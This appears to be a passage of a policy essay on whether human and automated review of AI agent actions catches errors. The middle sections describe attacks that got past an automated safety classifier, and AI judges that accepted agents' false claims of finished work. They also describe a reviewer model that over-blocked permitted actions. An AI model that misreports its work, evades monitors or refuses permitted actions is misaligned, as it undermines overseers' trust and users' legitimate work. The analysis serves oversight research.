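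Users also reject many plans and interrupt agents more as they gain experience. Anthropic cites such behaviour to argue that a law requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policy should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The experiments support the first claim. But the ability to intervene satisfies only some of the four premises, and someone who could stop an agent may have no reason to check what it is doing.

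Many errors are also reversible. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of Anthropic's sample of nearly a million API actions. But a long task is more likely to include one. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 80% of 200-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action.

Users also have to notice an action before they can reverse it, and they often miss silent defects. Some actions can be reversed only with someone else's help. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or sent it data, the agent's owner can't undo this alone.

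### Limits of automated reviewers

If people catch so little, a developer might prefer to rely on the classifier alone. A classifier doesn't tire, and a company can correct it for everyone at once. After the safety company Apollo Research shared attacks that auto mode had missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

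But the 89% from the permission experiment applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode allowed most of the unsafe actions. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, which doesn't check actions that Anthropic treats as routine. Anthropic's miss rate on its employees' sessions was lower, but the two results don't conflict, because Ji and colleagues made the task hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

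A more capable model doesn't necessarily review actions better. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model, its misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model had refused to give a verdict in every case that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another test, the stronger model wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23. A stronger model did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

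Automated reviewers also depend on their maker's definition of harm. Auto mode comes with more than twenty default rules, which Anthropic groups under destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting others. Users can change the rules, but few are likely to. The rules suit programming, but they would not catch a hotel the traveller dislikes or an accurate email the user will regret. The company that writes them also has to keep its agent convenient enough to sell, and stricter rules would interrupt more work.

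Even deciding which actions are risky involves judgement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The share of risky actions a reviewer is found to catch therefore depends partly on who labelled them.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when one model grades another and both arrive at the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct. Graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar errors. A company that uses its own model to check its own agent may therefore have a reviewer with much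 the same blind spots as the agent.

Using a different company's model to check the work may help only partly. *OSReward* (2026) compared AI judges of agents that operate computers and found that the main weakness in every model family was accepting unfinished work as a success, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on its screenshots. People checking browser agents made the same mistake when they believed the log of the pizza order, so adding a human reviewer might not solve the problem. Anthropic tries to avoid it by hiding the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

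*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) explains that combining people and AI helps when they make different kinds of error. A person is most useful for supplying knowledge the classifier lacks, such as who owns a file or whether a customer would object to a message. Asking people to search shell commands for danger mostly duplicates work the classifier does better. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if such changes are rare enough to get their full attention.

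### Who answers for a missed error

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

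Article 14 names a psychological weakness, automation bias, in the people it relies on, which is unusual for a law. But awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize such rules more broadly for assuming that oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

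The duty has not yet taken effect. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most email assistants and coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not cover them even then.

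In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green proposed requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight they rely on works. Companies that sell AI agents could face the same demand.

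Users may also take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The paper's examples include the pilots of a highly automated airliner that crashed.

Holding the reviewer responsible makes more sense for some AI failures than for others. A lawyer who cites a case invented by an AI had days to look it up and a professional duty to do so. Someone who approves one destructive command after 200 harmless ones had a few seconds, and most people miss errors under those conditions. Both technically approved the error, but holding the second person responsible would do little to prevent similar errors.

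Companies often don't make this distinction in their terms and notices. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are told to "double-check" an AI's work but get few of the tools they need to do so. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. A user can do this with a chatbot's draft, but not with an email that an agent has already sent.

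In the inspection model, making users liable raises *L*, their loss from a missed error, so more checks become worth their time. It doesn't change *q*, the chance that a check finds the error, and users can't check an action they never see, however much they stand to lose. Developers can change what users see, how often an agent consults them and whether the Stop button works. If users bear all the losses from missed errors, developers have less reason to improve these features.

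### What a developer should have to show

A developer that wants to count user review as a safeguard should therefore have to measure it. Reid and colleagues recommend using planted errors for this. They advise organisations with staff reviewers, but most of the method would also work for a consumer product. Five pieces of evidence would cover the four premises and the overlap with automated reviewers:

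- the share of harmful actions that users see before they take effect
- the detection rate for planted errors among ordinary users with a realistic workload, including late in a session, along with how often they refuse harmless actions
- the number of errors users catch that the automated reviewer misses
- how quickly a user can stop the agent, and how much of the harm they can then reverse
- how many requests a user can review before detection falls, and what the product does beyond that point

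These figures need to come from one test of the whole system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar end-to-end measure for AI companies' own staff, which counts gaps in automated monitoring and failures of human review together. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and the automated reviewer stops 850. Users see 60 of the other 150 in time and refuse 12, and 10 of those refusals stop the action. The developer could truthfully say that users refuse 20% of the harmful actions they see, but user review stopped only 1% of the 1,000.

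Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch when they have enough time with what they catch under a normal workload. If people find 80 of 100 planted errors with enough time and 30 at their usual pace, sending them fewer review requests might help them catch up to 50 more. The remaining 20 need a different safeguard, because reviewers missed them even with more time.

A test of how well users catch errors must include enough planted errors to support its claim. If users catch 40 of 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and wider if the errors are all of one kind. The test should also include silent defects, such as wrong dates or missing refunds, because users who catch obviously destructive commands may still overlook them.

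The more harm a product could do, the stronger the evidence its developer should have before relying on user review. An assistant that suggests restaurants hardly needs a study of how many errors users catch. A developer without such a study for an agent that can send money, disclose records or delete a company's data should assume that user review stops nothing, and make the agent acceptably safe by other means, such as spending limits, backups and restricted permissions. Users could still review the agent's actions as an extra safeguard.

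A measured detection rate also goes out of date. For example, a rate from July 2026 would not describe Claude Code's users in December, after the switch to auto mode. A developer would have to repeat the test after any major change to the model, the interface or the default settings.
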